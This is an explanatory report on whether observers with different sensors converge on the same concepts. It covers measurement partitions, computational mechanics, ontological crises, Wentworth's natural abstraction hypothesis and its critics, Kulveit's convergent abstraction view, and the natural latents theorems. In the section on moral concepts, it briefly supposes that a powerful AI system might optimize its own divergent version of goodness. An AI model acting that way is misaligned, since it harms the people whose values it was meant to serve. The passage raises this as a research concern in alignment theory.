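# Do observers with different sensors learn the same abstractions?

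## Observers, instruments and the distinctions they can draw

Agents in the same world can have different senses. A camera responds to light and a touch probe to contact, and a person born blind learns through touch and hearing much of what others learn through sight. Philosophers and computer scientists have both asked whether agents with different senses sort the world into the same concepts. The answer also matters for how agents pursue goals. A goal is stated in the concepts of some model of the world, and an agent with a different model can act on the goal only after somebody restates it in its own model's terms. Restating the goal is mostly routine if the two models contain the same concepts, but otherwise somebody has to decide which distinctions to keep.

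Here, an *observer* is any agent, human or artificial, that learns about the world only through its *instrument*, the set of sensors that turns states of the world into signals.

### Instruments as groupings of states

Formally, an instrument is a function $f$ from states of the world to signals, and usually many states give the same signal. Shalizi and Moore describe physical measurement this way in *What Is a Macrostate?*, a paper on the foundations of statistical mechanics. The full state of a gas lists the position and momentum of every particle, while a probe returns a few numbers. Two states $a$ and $b$ are equivalent when $f(a) = f(b)$. This relation divides the states into a partition, a set of groups in which each state belongs to exactly one group. From a single signal, the observer can tell only which group the world is in.

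Two instruments draw the same distinctions if they group states in the same way, whatever labels they give the groups. Exact Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers do this. Shalizi and Moore give a less obvious example. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, an observer who measures pressure and volume can tell apart exactly the same states as one who measures temperature and entropy, even though they have no variable in common.

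Other pairs of instruments differ in substance. One partition is finer than another when it splits some of the other's groups and merges none of them. Two partitions are incomparable when each splits a group that the other leaves whole. (Real instruments are also noisy, so that a state fixes only a probability for each signal. Shalizi and Moore set noise aside, and the example below does too.)

### Objects on a table

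Suppose each object on a table is a cube or a ball, red or blue, warm or cold, and an original or a perfect copy. These four features are independent, and both values of each are equally likely, so each of the sixteen underlying states has a probability of 1/16. No feature changes over time or affects another.

A camera registers shape and colour, while a touch probe registers shape and warmth. Neither registers originality, because a perfect copy differs from an original only in its history. The table numbers the sixteen states, and each row is one of the camera's four groups.

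| Camera's group | Warm original | Warm copy | Cold original | Cold copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cubes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Blue cubes | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Red balls | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Blue balls | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

The probe also has four groups, but they cut across the rows: warm cubes (1, 2, 5, 6), cold cubes (3, 4, 7, 8), warm balls (9, 10, 13, 14) and cold balls (11, 12, 15, 16). Neither partition refines the other, because the camera separates state 1 from state 5 but the probe does not, and the probe separates state 1 from state 3 but the camera does not. An observer with both instruments would have eight groups of two, each pairing an original with a copy, and further measurements with those instruments would never split the pairs. Shape is the only property that an observer could determine exactly with either instrument alone, and information theorists call it the common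 information of the two signals.

The set-up is artificial, but physical measurements can overlap in the same way. In *Beyond Multimodal Alignment*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated bodies that differ in stiffness, damping and yield force, the force beyond which a deformation becomes permanent. One measurement records how a body comes to rest after a small release. The motion stays elastic, so yield force does not affect it. The other records the body's response to very slow loading after all motion has settled, so damping does not affect it. Both measurements depend on stiffness, just as the camera and probe readings both depend on shape.

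### Latent variables and abstractions

An observer usually receives more than one signal. If it received $x$ a moment ago and receives $y$ now, the world must be in a state that gives $y$ and could have followed from one that gives $x$. Each further signal can make the groups of possible states smaller. Take a particle that moves at constant velocity past a device that reports only position. Two readings determine the velocity, but one does not. Velocity is then a *latent variable*, a quantity in the observer's model that the observer never reads directly but that explains its readings.

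Nothing like this can happen on the table, where the camera's second signal only repeats its first. If warm objects slowly faded, a camera could learn which objects were warm by observing them over time. The assumption that no feature affects another rules this out. It is a strong assumption, since most features of real objects do affect others.

An *abstraction* is a summary of the world that keeps some distinctions and drops the rest. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) treats the quality of an abstraction as relative to a set of queries about the system it summarizes. For example, the textbook picture of a mass on a frictionless plane replaces trillions of atoms with a few numbers, such as the mass, its position and velocity, and the angle of the plane. These numbers are useful for answering questions about motion but useless for questions about temperature.

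To measure the loss, Millidge answers the queries using the probability distribution over full states that fits the summary and assumes nothing else (the maximum-entropy distribution), then compares the answers with those of the real system. The difference is the abstraction's "leakiness". A summary with no leakiness is perfect for those queries, but may not be for any others. If a query has the same answer in every state, every abstraction is perfect for it. It therefore makes little sense to call an abstraction good without saying which queries it has to answer.

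### The predictive quotient

For an observer whose queries all concern its own future signals, one abstraction is provably the best. The proof comes from computational mechanics, a branch of statistical physics that looks for the smallest model able to predict a stream of data. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, cut a stream of signals at the present moment into a history and a future. They count two histories $h$ and $h'$ as equivalent when both give every possible future the same probability:

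$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h').$$

A *causal state* is a group of histories that lead to the same predictions. A *predictive quotient* is any grouping, whether of histories or of states of the world, that merges everything from which an observer would make the same predictions. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies this rule to one-dimensional chains of magnetic spins.

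Shalizi and Crutchfield also describe how to reach the grouping in steps. Suppose a lamp repeats the cycle off, off, on. An observer who has watched it for a while is in one of three positions: the lamp has just been on (A), it has been off once since then (B), or it has been off twice (C).

1. Group the histories by what they predict for the next signal alone. A and B both predict "off" and C predicts "on", which gives two groups.
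2. Group them by the next two signals. A predicts "off, off", B predicts "off, on" and C predicts "on, off", so the first group splits and there are now three.
3. Continue with three signals, four, and so on. Nothing splits any further, and the three groups are the causal states.

The lamp's present signal alone gives two groups, "on" (A) and "off" (B and C). The predictive quotient is finer than the instrument's grouping here because the history contains information that the latest signal lacks. It can also be coarser. Shalizi and Moore describe measuring the pressure and internal energy of a litre of ideal gas once a year. The molecules mix so thoroughly between readings that one year's values don't help predict the next year's, so the predictive quotient puts every reading in a single group.

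Several theorems distinguish the causal states from other groupings of histories. No other grouping predicts the future signals better. Any grouping that predicts equally well must be a refinement of the causal states, meaning that each of its groups lies inside a single causal state (histories of probability zero aside). Of all these groupings, the causal states therefore need the least memory, which Shalizi and Crutchfield measure by entropy, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the current group. For the lamp, the entropy is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. Any grouping that matches the causal states in both accuracy and memory is the same grouping under different labels.

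The theorems assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every sequence of signals and predicts from past signals alone, that the signals and time steps are discrete, and that the statistics of the process stay constant. No real learner knows the probabilities exactly, but Shalizi and Moore report that, under mild statistical assumptions, some algorithms converge on the correct causal states given enough data.

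Two observers who receive the same stream, and who both predict it as accurately and as simply as possible, must arrive at the same groups, because the best grouping is unique. Observers with different instruments receive different streams, so this result does not guarantee that they will share concepts.

Even a single observer gets different groups when it has to predict different things. An observer who needs to predict only the lamp's next signal can merge A with B without losing accuracy. Shalizi and Crutchfield make the general point that causal states are the most economical choice for predicting futures of every length, but a shorter horizon may allow a coarser grouping. The choice of variables matters at least as much. Shalizi and Moore compare two descriptions of a cubic centimetre of argon. Specifying the current state takes 33.3 bits if the observer follows only the internal energy,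 and about $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits if the observer follows every particle. Both descriptions are correct, and each has its own causal states. The physics determines the groups only after the observer has chosen what to measure and predict.

The same holds on the table. If the camera has to predict its own next signal, its predictive quotient has four groups, the rows of the table. If it has to predict the probe's next signal, it has only two. The camera then makes the same prediction for a red cube and a blue cube, that the probe will register a cube with even odds of warm and cold, so colour makes no difference. Tan and colleagues build this dependence into their definition by making equivalence relative to an apparatus and a set of interventions. Two objects are equivalent if they respond alike, on that apparatus, to every intervention in the set.

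### Whose predictions count

A *utility function* assigns each state of the world a number that says how good it is. In practice, an agent evaluates states of its model of the world, and that model can change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined this goal as a condition on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model. The agent then needs a *translation*, a restatement of its utility function that applies to the new model.

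One possible solution is to define the utility function over the agent's signals, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and any signal is only a proxy for those. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on human values and latent variables, gives an example in which an AI system shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide in a distant country, but the viewer does not notice it from the pictures. The viewer ranks the worlds about equally, but would still prefer the one without the genocide. The viewer cares about a latent variable in their own model, and the pictures do not determine its value.

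A translation therefore has to carry over distinctions between states. The predictive quotient is an obvious candidate for choosing them, since it keeps every distinction that affects prediction and merges states that support the same predictions. De Blanc's method is similar in that it matches the states of two models by the predictions they support, but it assumes that both models use the same fixed set of sensor signals. De Blanc leaves the case where an agent's sensors are replaced to later work.

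That case shows that the rule to keep whatever helps prediction is incomplete until someone specifies whose predictions count. A *value distinction* is a difference between two states that changes their utility. If a quotient puts two such states in one group, any utility function defined on the groups must give both the same number, so the distinction is lost. Translation into the probe's groups preserves a preference for warm objects but loses a preference for red ones, and translation into the camera's groups does the reverse. The choice of observer would hardly matter if observers with different instruments converged on the same groups, so evidence about convergence bears on translation.

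### Three questions about agreement

Much of that evidence is a single score for how well two systems agree, which can reflect different things. It helps to ask separately whether two observers are able to draw the same distinction, whether they actually draw it, and whether they arrange items in similar ways.

What observers can distinguish depends on their instruments and on how the features of the world affect one another over time. The camera and the probe can both tell cubes from balls, but on this table the camera cannot learn to tell a warm cube from a cold one, however it is trained.

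The distinctions observers actually draw also depend on learning. A network trained only to sort the camera's images by shape may well discard colour, and by Millidge's standard its abstraction would be no worse for doing so. So if two trained systems use different concepts, the cause may be their tasks or data rather than their sensors.

A trained network encodes each input as a vector of internal activity, its *representation* of that input, and the distances between these vectors describe how the network arranges the inputs. *Representational similarity* is the degree to which two systems arrange the same items alike. It is comparatively easy to measure, but it can overstate or understate how far two systems draw the same distinctions. Suppose the camera's representation separates objects mainly by shape, so that a difference in shape adds 3 to the squared distance between two objects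 and a difference in colour adds 1. Suppose the probe's representation does the same with warmth in place of colour. For pairs of objects drawn at random, the two sets of squared distances then have a correlation of 0.9, although the camera cannot detect warmth and the probe cannot detect colour. A second camera that reverses the first camera's weights, with 1 for shape and 3 for colour, draws exactly the same distinctions as the first, but the correlation between the two cameras is only 0.6.

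The same concern applies to real systems, although they are messier. Tan and colleagues warn that models with similar representations of sensor data can still make different physical predictions, so they compare what their models predict about an object instead of how close the models' vectors are.

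## What the convergence hypothesis claims about sensors

The best-known version of the idea that different observers reach the same concepts is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), set it out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He divided it into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer variables than the system itself contains everything about it that matters far away.
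- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and speech.
- *Convergence*: minds of many different designs learn roughly these summaries and reason with them.

A gear contains an enormous number of jostling atoms, but anyone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs to know only its angle of rotation. Noise between the gear and distant parts of the machine wipes out information about the other details.

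In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth explains "far away" using closed surfaces nested around an object like the layers of an onion. Things inside a surface can affect things outside it only through the surface, so information must cross every layer to matter at a great distance, and most of it is lost on the way. His host, Daniel Filan, raised the case of a house with two directional antennas, one transmitting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agreed that the abstractions can depend on the direction in which one leaves the house. He treats the broadcast as an abstraction that belongs to the cone of space the beam fills, much as a rotation speed belongs to a gear. Observers with the same sensors can therefore encounter different abstractions if they are in different positions.

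Abstractability is a claim only about the world, so differences between observers' sensors cannot be evidence against it. They do matter to convergence, the claim Wentworth had developed least in 2022. When Filan asked which agents convergence covers, Wentworth answered that his mathematics did not yet address the question.

### The argument from the gas

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a sealed box whose molecules collide without losing energy. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities. After a short time, the only facts about the starting state that still help predict the gas are those that collisions cannot change: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth concludes that these quantities are the right summary for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, as long as it has some uncertainty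 about the starting state, as any real observer does.

More precise sensors do surprisingly little to change this. Suppose an initial error $\delta$ grows to $\delta e^{rt}$ after a time $t$. It reaches a size $L$, large enough to make the prediction worthless, when

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{L}{\delta}.$$

An instrument a thousand times more precise extends this time by $(\ln 1000)/r$, or about $6.9/r$. Another thousandfold improvement adds only the same amount.

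The researcher Martín Soto challenged the example in a conversation with Wentworth, published as *Natural abstractions are observer dependent*. They took the summary to be pressure, volume and temperature, which for an ideal gas draw the same distinctions as energy, number and volume. Soto pointed out that pressure and the position of one chosen molecule partition the microscopic states of the gas differently. Because all the molecules are alike, an observer who cares about where that one is can learn essentially nothing about it from the pressure.

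Wentworth answered that no other summary would serve this observer better. Because of chaos, pressure, volume and temperature predict the molecule's later position as well as anything short of an extremely precise measurement of the earlier state. If the observer wants something as fine as the tenth binary digit of the position, no summary helps, so the best one is empty. He also denied that observers can freely choose which partitions to track. Their measurements limit the information they have, and they can choose only how much of it to discard.

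Soto then restated the point in terms of sensors, and Wentworth agreed with the restatement. Let $S$ be the set of partitions that an observer's sensors allow it to track. Pressure, volume and temperature are a natural summary for people because they contain almost all the information in $S$. An observer with other sensors would have a different $S$, and possibly a different summary.

This seems to contradict his claim that the summary is the same for humans and aliens, but the two are compatible. Write $\lambda$ for the conserved quantities, $s$ for an observer's present signal and $y$ for the state of the gas much later. If nothing else about the present still matters by then,

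$$P(y \mid s) = \sum_{\lambda} P(y \mid \lambda)\,P(\lambda \mid s).$$

The signal affects the prediction only through what it reveals about $\lambda$. Whatever its sensors, no observer can predict better than one who knows $\lambda$ exactly, and in that sense the summary is a property of the gas. But sensors determine how much of $\lambda$ an observer learns. Someone with a thermometer, a pressure gauge and a ruler can work out all of it. Someone with only a ruler learns just the volume, and so groups together gases of equal volume that the first observer can tell apart.

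### Making up for a missing sense

Soto asked why this did not worry Wentworth, who hopes to find human concepts inside AI systems. Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. In a game where players learn the winning condition only near the end, a good player uses the early turns to collect resources and information that would be useful under almost any condition. An agent with such a goal benefits from learning many abstractions and from being able to learn others when it needs them. Wentworth claimed that people can already learn practically any natural abstraction once they focus on it.

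Soto applied the hypothesis to sensors. Human eyes cannot see infrared, but people have built thermal cameras and now reason about infrared almost as if they saw it. Two agents who keep extending their senses in this way might end up tracking nearly the same partitions, however different they were at the start. Soto found this idea reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it.

The physics of the gas destroys all but a few distinctions, whereas in the infrared case the distinction exists all along and observers have to work to reach it. They can do so only if the hidden property affects something they can already detect. Soto assumes that it does, because simple laws such as those of physics connect all the partitions. That assumption is false for the table of cubes and balls, so the camera can never learn about warmth.

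An observer can also know that a variable exists without being able to measure it. For example, one comment on the conversation notes that long before anyone could read a genome, people could infer that something carries the information that makes members of a tree species alike. So someone can translate a goal about warmth for any agent whose model includes warmth, but an agent that cannot measure warmth will often be unable to tell whether it has met the goal.

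### The two cameras

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that came out after the Soto conversation, makes a broader attack. Its author thinks that when systems do share abstractions, the reason is almost entirely that the systems are similar. The argument about sensors runs as follows:

1. Two systems view the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera that is otherwise identical. They have the same goals and the same freedom to explore.
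2. Afterwards, the system with the colour camera has a concept of blue and the other does not.
3. Hardly anyone would count this against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the camera so obviously explains it.
4. For any other abstraction, someone could likewise devise a sensor that keeps a system from forming it.
5. The hypothesis must therefore contain an unstated condition, that the two systems' sensors deliver roughly the same information.

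The author only suspects that step 4 is true, but it is hard to deny, because a sensor that always gives the same signal would keep an observer from learning any abstraction. Step 4 does little to refute the hypothesis, though, since the hypothesis concerns a wide variety of minds and can hold despite some exceptions.

Step 2 is more doubtful. The systems can act on the world, so the one with the black-and-white camera could look at the scene through blue glass. Blue objects would stay fairly bright and red ones would darken, and with several filters the system could sort surfaces by colour. Whether it would use them depends on whether colour helps with anything it is trying to do.

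A comment on the essay makes a similar objection. The author imagined a deafblind person with only a sense of smell, who would presumably form different abstractions from a sighted person. The commenter replied that actual deafblind people manage the same abstractions as everyone else, and cited Helen Keller, who learned to speak without hearing. But Keller had touch, so her case shows that one rich sense can replace others and doesn't show what smell alone could do.

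### Is the hypothesis trivial?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that the hypothesis needs observers to be similar in four ways: their sensors, environments, constraints and goals. Someone who has never come across a laptop, for example, has no concept of one, but that difference in environment doesn't count against the hypothesis. The essay uses a game to illustrate the need for similar constraints and goals.

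The game takes place on a grid of six by six pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it, scoring a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with unlimited memory can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but one that has to be short will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" instead. If the sensors and the world stay the same but the rules change to reward white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central four-by-four square, a short program needs "rim" and "centre", and the two halves are no longer useful.

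With all four conditions added, the author argues, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that systems alike in every respect will form the same abstractions. Its supporters could accept the conditions. They could name particular abstractions that persist under any change of sensor or goal, or measure how fast abstractions diverge as the systems become less alike. They could also defend abstractability alone. For example, general relativity may be the correct account of gravity even though many agents will never need it or understand its mathematics.

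In the comments on the essay, Wentworth accepted only that the environments must be mostly the same. He argued that systems with different goals and constraints should still converge if those goals and constraints reward general-purpose capabilities and the systems acquire them. If such systems failed to converge, he wrote, that would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. Sensors can differ too, but the more they differ, the more capable the observers must be. People cannot see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, yet all of these became useful concepts as human capabilities grew.

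Wentworth claims that reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be both correct and computationally efficient, and that highly capable systems will therefore nearly always use them. He does not claim that other ways of thinking are impossible. An agent with enormous computing power could make correct predictions by simulating every particle, without using any abstractions. An agent could also use a poor abstraction and make mistakes.

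### Subsets of one set

If only highly capable systems converge fully, the hypothesis must also explain what weaker ones learn. Wentworth proposes that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions and that a weaker agent uses some part of it. Two weak agents with similar sensors will tend to use similar parts.

In *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed account and critique of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) distinguish two claims. The first is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same relatively small body of information. Some might track a gear's angle and speed and others its mass or temperature, but none track the thermal motion of a particular atom in the gear. The second is that this body of information comes in roughly separate pieces. If the second claim were false, one system might track the gear's speed $\omega$ and another a mixture $a\omega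 + bT$ of speed and temperature, with any values of $a$ and $b$. There would then be a continuous range of possible concepts, and two observers might never use quite the same one.

The subset version avoids the charge of triviality because it restricts how observers may differ, while still allowing them to differ a good deal. The camera and the probe from the table fit it, since each tracks two of the same four features. But the example also shows that a shared set guarantees little, because two observers can draw on it and have only one feature in common, or none.

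The reply to the two cameras has a weakness because it relies on greater capability to close the gap. If observers with different sensors fail to converge, a supporter can always say they were not capable enough. The claim is testable only if someone measures capability independently, for instance by how well each observer predicts events or achieves a range of goals, and then checks whether more capable observers agree more.

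An observer may also be able to learn an abstraction without actually using it. Honeybees dance to tell other bees where to find flowers. People can understand the dance, but it took years of study, and *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against calling that natural convergence when one side had to set out to learn the other's concepts. A comment on the Soto conversation adds that a new abstraction may depend on many layers of simpler ones, which an agent with limited resources may be unable to learn. The commenter considers the ideal gas a misleading example because it has just one useful summary, while most real situations have a great many, at many levels of detail. Agents able to learn all of these summaries would still learn different ones if they had different uses for them.

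### Convergence without a privileged set

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, proposed a weaker hypothesis in May 2026. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, he compares shared concepts to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. But the shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water and look nothing like sharks.

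Kulveit likewise expects minds to converge if they face similar pressures and learn from similar data. Some pressures are nearly universal. Computation always takes resources, so any mind benefits from compressing what it knows. An apple has roughly $10^{25}$ degrees of freedom at the atomic level, but a few variables such as position and momentum are usually enough to describe it. Kulveit therefore expects very different minds to share the idea of a body in space.

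The data that minds share come in layers: all minds share the laws of physics, and some also share a scale of size and time, a set of sensors, or a body of human writing and pictures. Kulveit expects aliens to discover arithmetic, geometry and causes. If they also lived at about the human scale, they would probably have concepts like liquid, container and tool, and if they studied Earth, they might learn the concepts of apple, chair and money. He treats sensors as a separate layer because he thinks an agent that relies mostly on vision learns different abstractions from one that relies on sonar or smell. A commenter objected that agents with different senses should still share many abstractions, since every agent needs to predict well and use its resources efficiently. Kulveit's list of what aliens would discover implies that such agents would share some, so he and the commenter disagree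 about how many.

His main evidence concerns image classifiers, neural networks that learn to name what a picture shows. A classifier and a person will usually both recognize an apple in an ordinary photograph. But someone can deliberately alter the photograph, so slightly that people barely notice, to make the classifier confidently label it a toaster. The classifier and the person have different concepts of an apple, but the difference stays hidden until someone searches for images that expose it.

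Kulveit then describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several copies of each image at different resolutions and required the labels to agree across them. By his account, the classifiers became much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. Kulveit concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on the design of the network as well as the images.

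The classifier's sensor draws the same distinctions as before in this case, because anyone can compute the smaller copies from the original image, so they add no information. If Kulveit's account is right, two observers with identical sensors can learn different concepts from the same pictures, and the difference may not show up on ordinary pictures. Wentworth's supporters could reply that a classifier that only labels photographs is a narrow system, so they would expect its concepts to match human ones imperfectly. Making its task more demanding brought its concepts closer to human ones, as they would predict.

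Kulveit thinks most evidence for natural abstractions, including evidence for the related Platonic Representation Hypothesis about neural networks, fits his weaker claim just as well. He accepts that theorems about natural latents identify one source of convergence, but denies that they settle which abstractions a given learner will use.

Kulveit is most concerned about moral concepts. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 3 has led some people to think that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of goodness. Kulveit argues that handing important decisions to AI systems is safer if the concept is natural. If human and AI concepts of goodness agree only within a narrow range of conditions, they might match in nearly every ordinary case but differ once a powerful system optimizes for its own version. He does not know which is true, and the comparison with apples cannot settle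 it.

Other writers doubt that such concepts are natural. One commenter on Kulveit's post guesses that different kinds of agents would not robustly converge on the human idea of "good". A commenter on *The Plan* expects concepts such as love and humour to depend on the mind's architecture. If so, two observers could agree about every physical object and still lack a shared concept for something one of them values.

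### What each version predicts

For two observers who live in the same world but have different sensors, the three positions lead to different expectations.

| Position | At modest capability | As capability grows | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth: one discrete set of natural abstractions | Each observer uses part of the set, and the parts may overlap little | The parts grow and overlap more | Highly capable, general-purpose observers who still rely on different abstractions |
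| Kulveit: convergence under shared pressures and data | Overlap in basic concepts such as objects and causes, less in those tied to one sense | No general rule, and agreement may fail under strong optimization | Detailed agreement between observers with little in common, even under optimization |
| *Abstractions are not Natural*: similarity of the systems | Overlap only as far as the sensors, constraints and goals are alike | More overlap only if one observer sets out to learn the other's concepts | Agreement that persists when sensors and goals differ widely |

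Agreement between today's AI models is weak evidence for choosing among these positions, because many of the models learn from photographs and text that people produced. *An Ontology of Representations*, a critique published in February 2026, argues that such systems converge on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. All three positions predict agreement in that case. A better test would give observers different sensors while keeping their world, goals and learning methods the same, and would then vary their capability.

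The gear example also offers a way to test whether the set of abstractions is discrete. Suppose an observer's only instrument gives a single reading that mixes the gear's speed with its temperature. Speed responds at once to a push and temperature changes slowly, so a long enough record of readings may allow the observer to separate the two. If Wentworth is right, capable observers should learn to separate them whatever the proportions of the mixture, and end up with the same two variables as someone with a speedometer and a thermometer. If their concepts instead mixed speed and temperature in the same proportions as their instruments, that would count against a discrete set.

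## What can be proved about concepts shared by two observers

Two people can make identical predictions from models with very different internal parts, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Identical predictions therefore don't guarantee shared concepts in general, but *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that some latent variables are exceptions. If a latent variable meets two conditions, anyone who predicts the same data and fully explains how the parts of that data depend on each other can work out the variable from their own concepts.

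### Two models of the same data

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two modellers, Alice and Bob, who study the same data. The data come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which might be the first and second 500 rolls of a die. Alice and Bob agree on where to divide the data, and their models $M^A$ and $M^B$ give every outcome the same probability:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid M^A) = P(x_1, x_2 \mid M^B).$$

Each model also has a latent variable, $\Lambda^A$ or $\Lambda^B$, that accounts for all the dependence between the two parts. This condition is *mediation*. Formally, the parts are independent for anyone who knows the value $\lambda$ of the latent:

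$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

Suppose the die has an unknown bias. The first 500 rolls help predict the next 500, but only because they reveal the bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the next 500 rolls from the first 500, so the bias is a mediator.

Bob can use any mediator, and Alice doesn't know which. She wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of his, so that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out hers. A goal she states in terms of her latent would then translate exactly into Bob's model.

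Whether she can have this guarantee depends on a second condition, *redundancy*. A variable $R$ is redundant if each part of the data determines it alone:

$$R = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A *natural latent* is a variable that meets two conditions: an observer can estimate it from any of several parts of a system, and those parts are independent of each other given its value. A bicycle's colour in a picture illustrates the first condition, because someone can read it off any of several small patches. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and the molecular details of two well-separated chunks are almost independent once the temperature is known.

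### Why the guarantee holds

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that every mediator $\Lambda$ determines every redundant variable $R$. The proof is short if both conditions hold exactly.

1. Fix a value of $\Lambda$. The two parts of the data are now independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
2. These two quantities are always equal, since both are $R$. So $R$ is independent of itself.
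3. Only a constant is independent of itself. For each value of $\Lambda$, then, $R$ has just one possible value, which means that $\Lambda$ determines $R$.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent is a mediator, so it determines hers, and she has her guarantee.

Among latents that explain all the dependence in the data, the natural ones are exactly those with guaranteed translation. To see why no others have this guarantee, suppose Alice's latent is always a function of Bob's. Bob's latent could be $X_1$, since someone who knows all of $X_1$ can learn nothing further about it from $X_2$, or it could be $X_2$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ must therefore each determine Alice's latent alone, which is the redundancy condition. Her latent already satisfies the mediation condition, so it is natural.

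The proof of the "only if" half relies on Bob being free to use half of the raw data as a latent, which is allowed but odd. If he had to be more economical, the guarantee might extend to other latents. Redundancy alone is enough to guarantee translation, because a redundant variable is a function of any mediator Bob might use, even if it explains only some of the dependence. A latent that also satisfies mediation captures everything that one part of the data reveals about the other.

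The guarantee is only that Bob's latent determines Alice's. For example, if Bob's latent is $X_1$ itself, it contains everything in Alice's latent and usually much more, which she may have no way to express. But if both use natural latents over the same two parts, each latent determines the other, so they have the same concept under different labels.

Even then, the two observers must divide the data in the same way, because the natural latent depends on which parts they compare. On the table of cubes and balls, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two successive readings from the camera. The second repeats the first, so the natural latent is shape and colour together. If $X_2$ is instead the touch probe's reading, the natural latent is shape alone, because the probe doesn't register colour.

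### Approximate natural latents

Exact redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors. They measure the failure of redundancy by the entropy that remains in the variable for someone who has seen one part of the data, and the failure of mediation by the dependence that remains between the parts for someone who knows the latent. If these errors are at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, then

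$$H(R \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

The left-hand side is the average uncertainty about $R$ that remains for someone who knows the mediator.

In the paper's example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each, which is whichever side came up more often. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median is almost redundant, because both batches nearly always have the same one unless the coin is close to fair. By the paper's calculation, the median of one batch has only 0.058 bits of entropy for someone who has seen the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

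One roll of a die provides little evidence about its bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate. Wentworth and Lorell therefore get much tighter bounds by treating 1,000 rolls as two groups of 500 instead of 1,000 separate parts.

### Observers with different signals

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the same observables, and observers with different instruments may not meet this condition. The touch probe's data contain no colours, so an observer with only the probe may have no probabilities for the camera's signals. If Bob's probabilities differ from Alice's, step 2 of the proof can fail, because Alice may be certain that $f_1(X_1)$ equals $f_2(X_2)$ while they can differ under Bob's model.

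The theorems apply to any observables that both modellers predict alike, even if they disagree about others. A sighted person and a blind person who hear the same speech could meet this condition for what they hear, but not for what only one of them can sense.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems can also be applied to different instruments in another way, which is original to this report. Let $X_1$ be one observer's signal and $X_2$ the other's when both sense the same object. Alice and Bob are now two analysts who have paired records from both instruments and agree on the joint statistics. The observers never need to see each other's signals.

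On this reading, a redundant variable is one that each observer can compute from its own signal, and a mediator is one that accounts for all the information the two signals share. A natural latent over the two signals is both, so it is a concept available to both observers that includes everything either could learn about the other's signal from its own.

### How much two signals have in common

Information theorists have studied such variables since the 1970s. *Gács–Körner common information* is the entropy of the most informative variable that two parties can each compute exactly from their own signals:

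$$K(X;Y) = \max_W H(W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad W = f(X) = g(Y).$$

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives the example of two perception systems that watch the same road junction. One labels a vehicle "car" where the other distinguishes "sedan" from "SUV". The finest labelling that each can compute alone, and on which they always agree, has three labels: light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person. Any other labelling they can both compute is a coarser version of this one. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015), a cryptography paper, proves this in general.

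The variable $W$ comes from a graph with one observer's signals on the left, the other's on the right, and a line between two signals whenever the same object can produce both. Each separate cluster of connected signals is one value of $W$. If all the signals form a single cluster, $W$ is constant and the common information is zero.

Two other quantities help to interpret this one. *Mutual information* measures how much one signal reduces uncertainty about the other:

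$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

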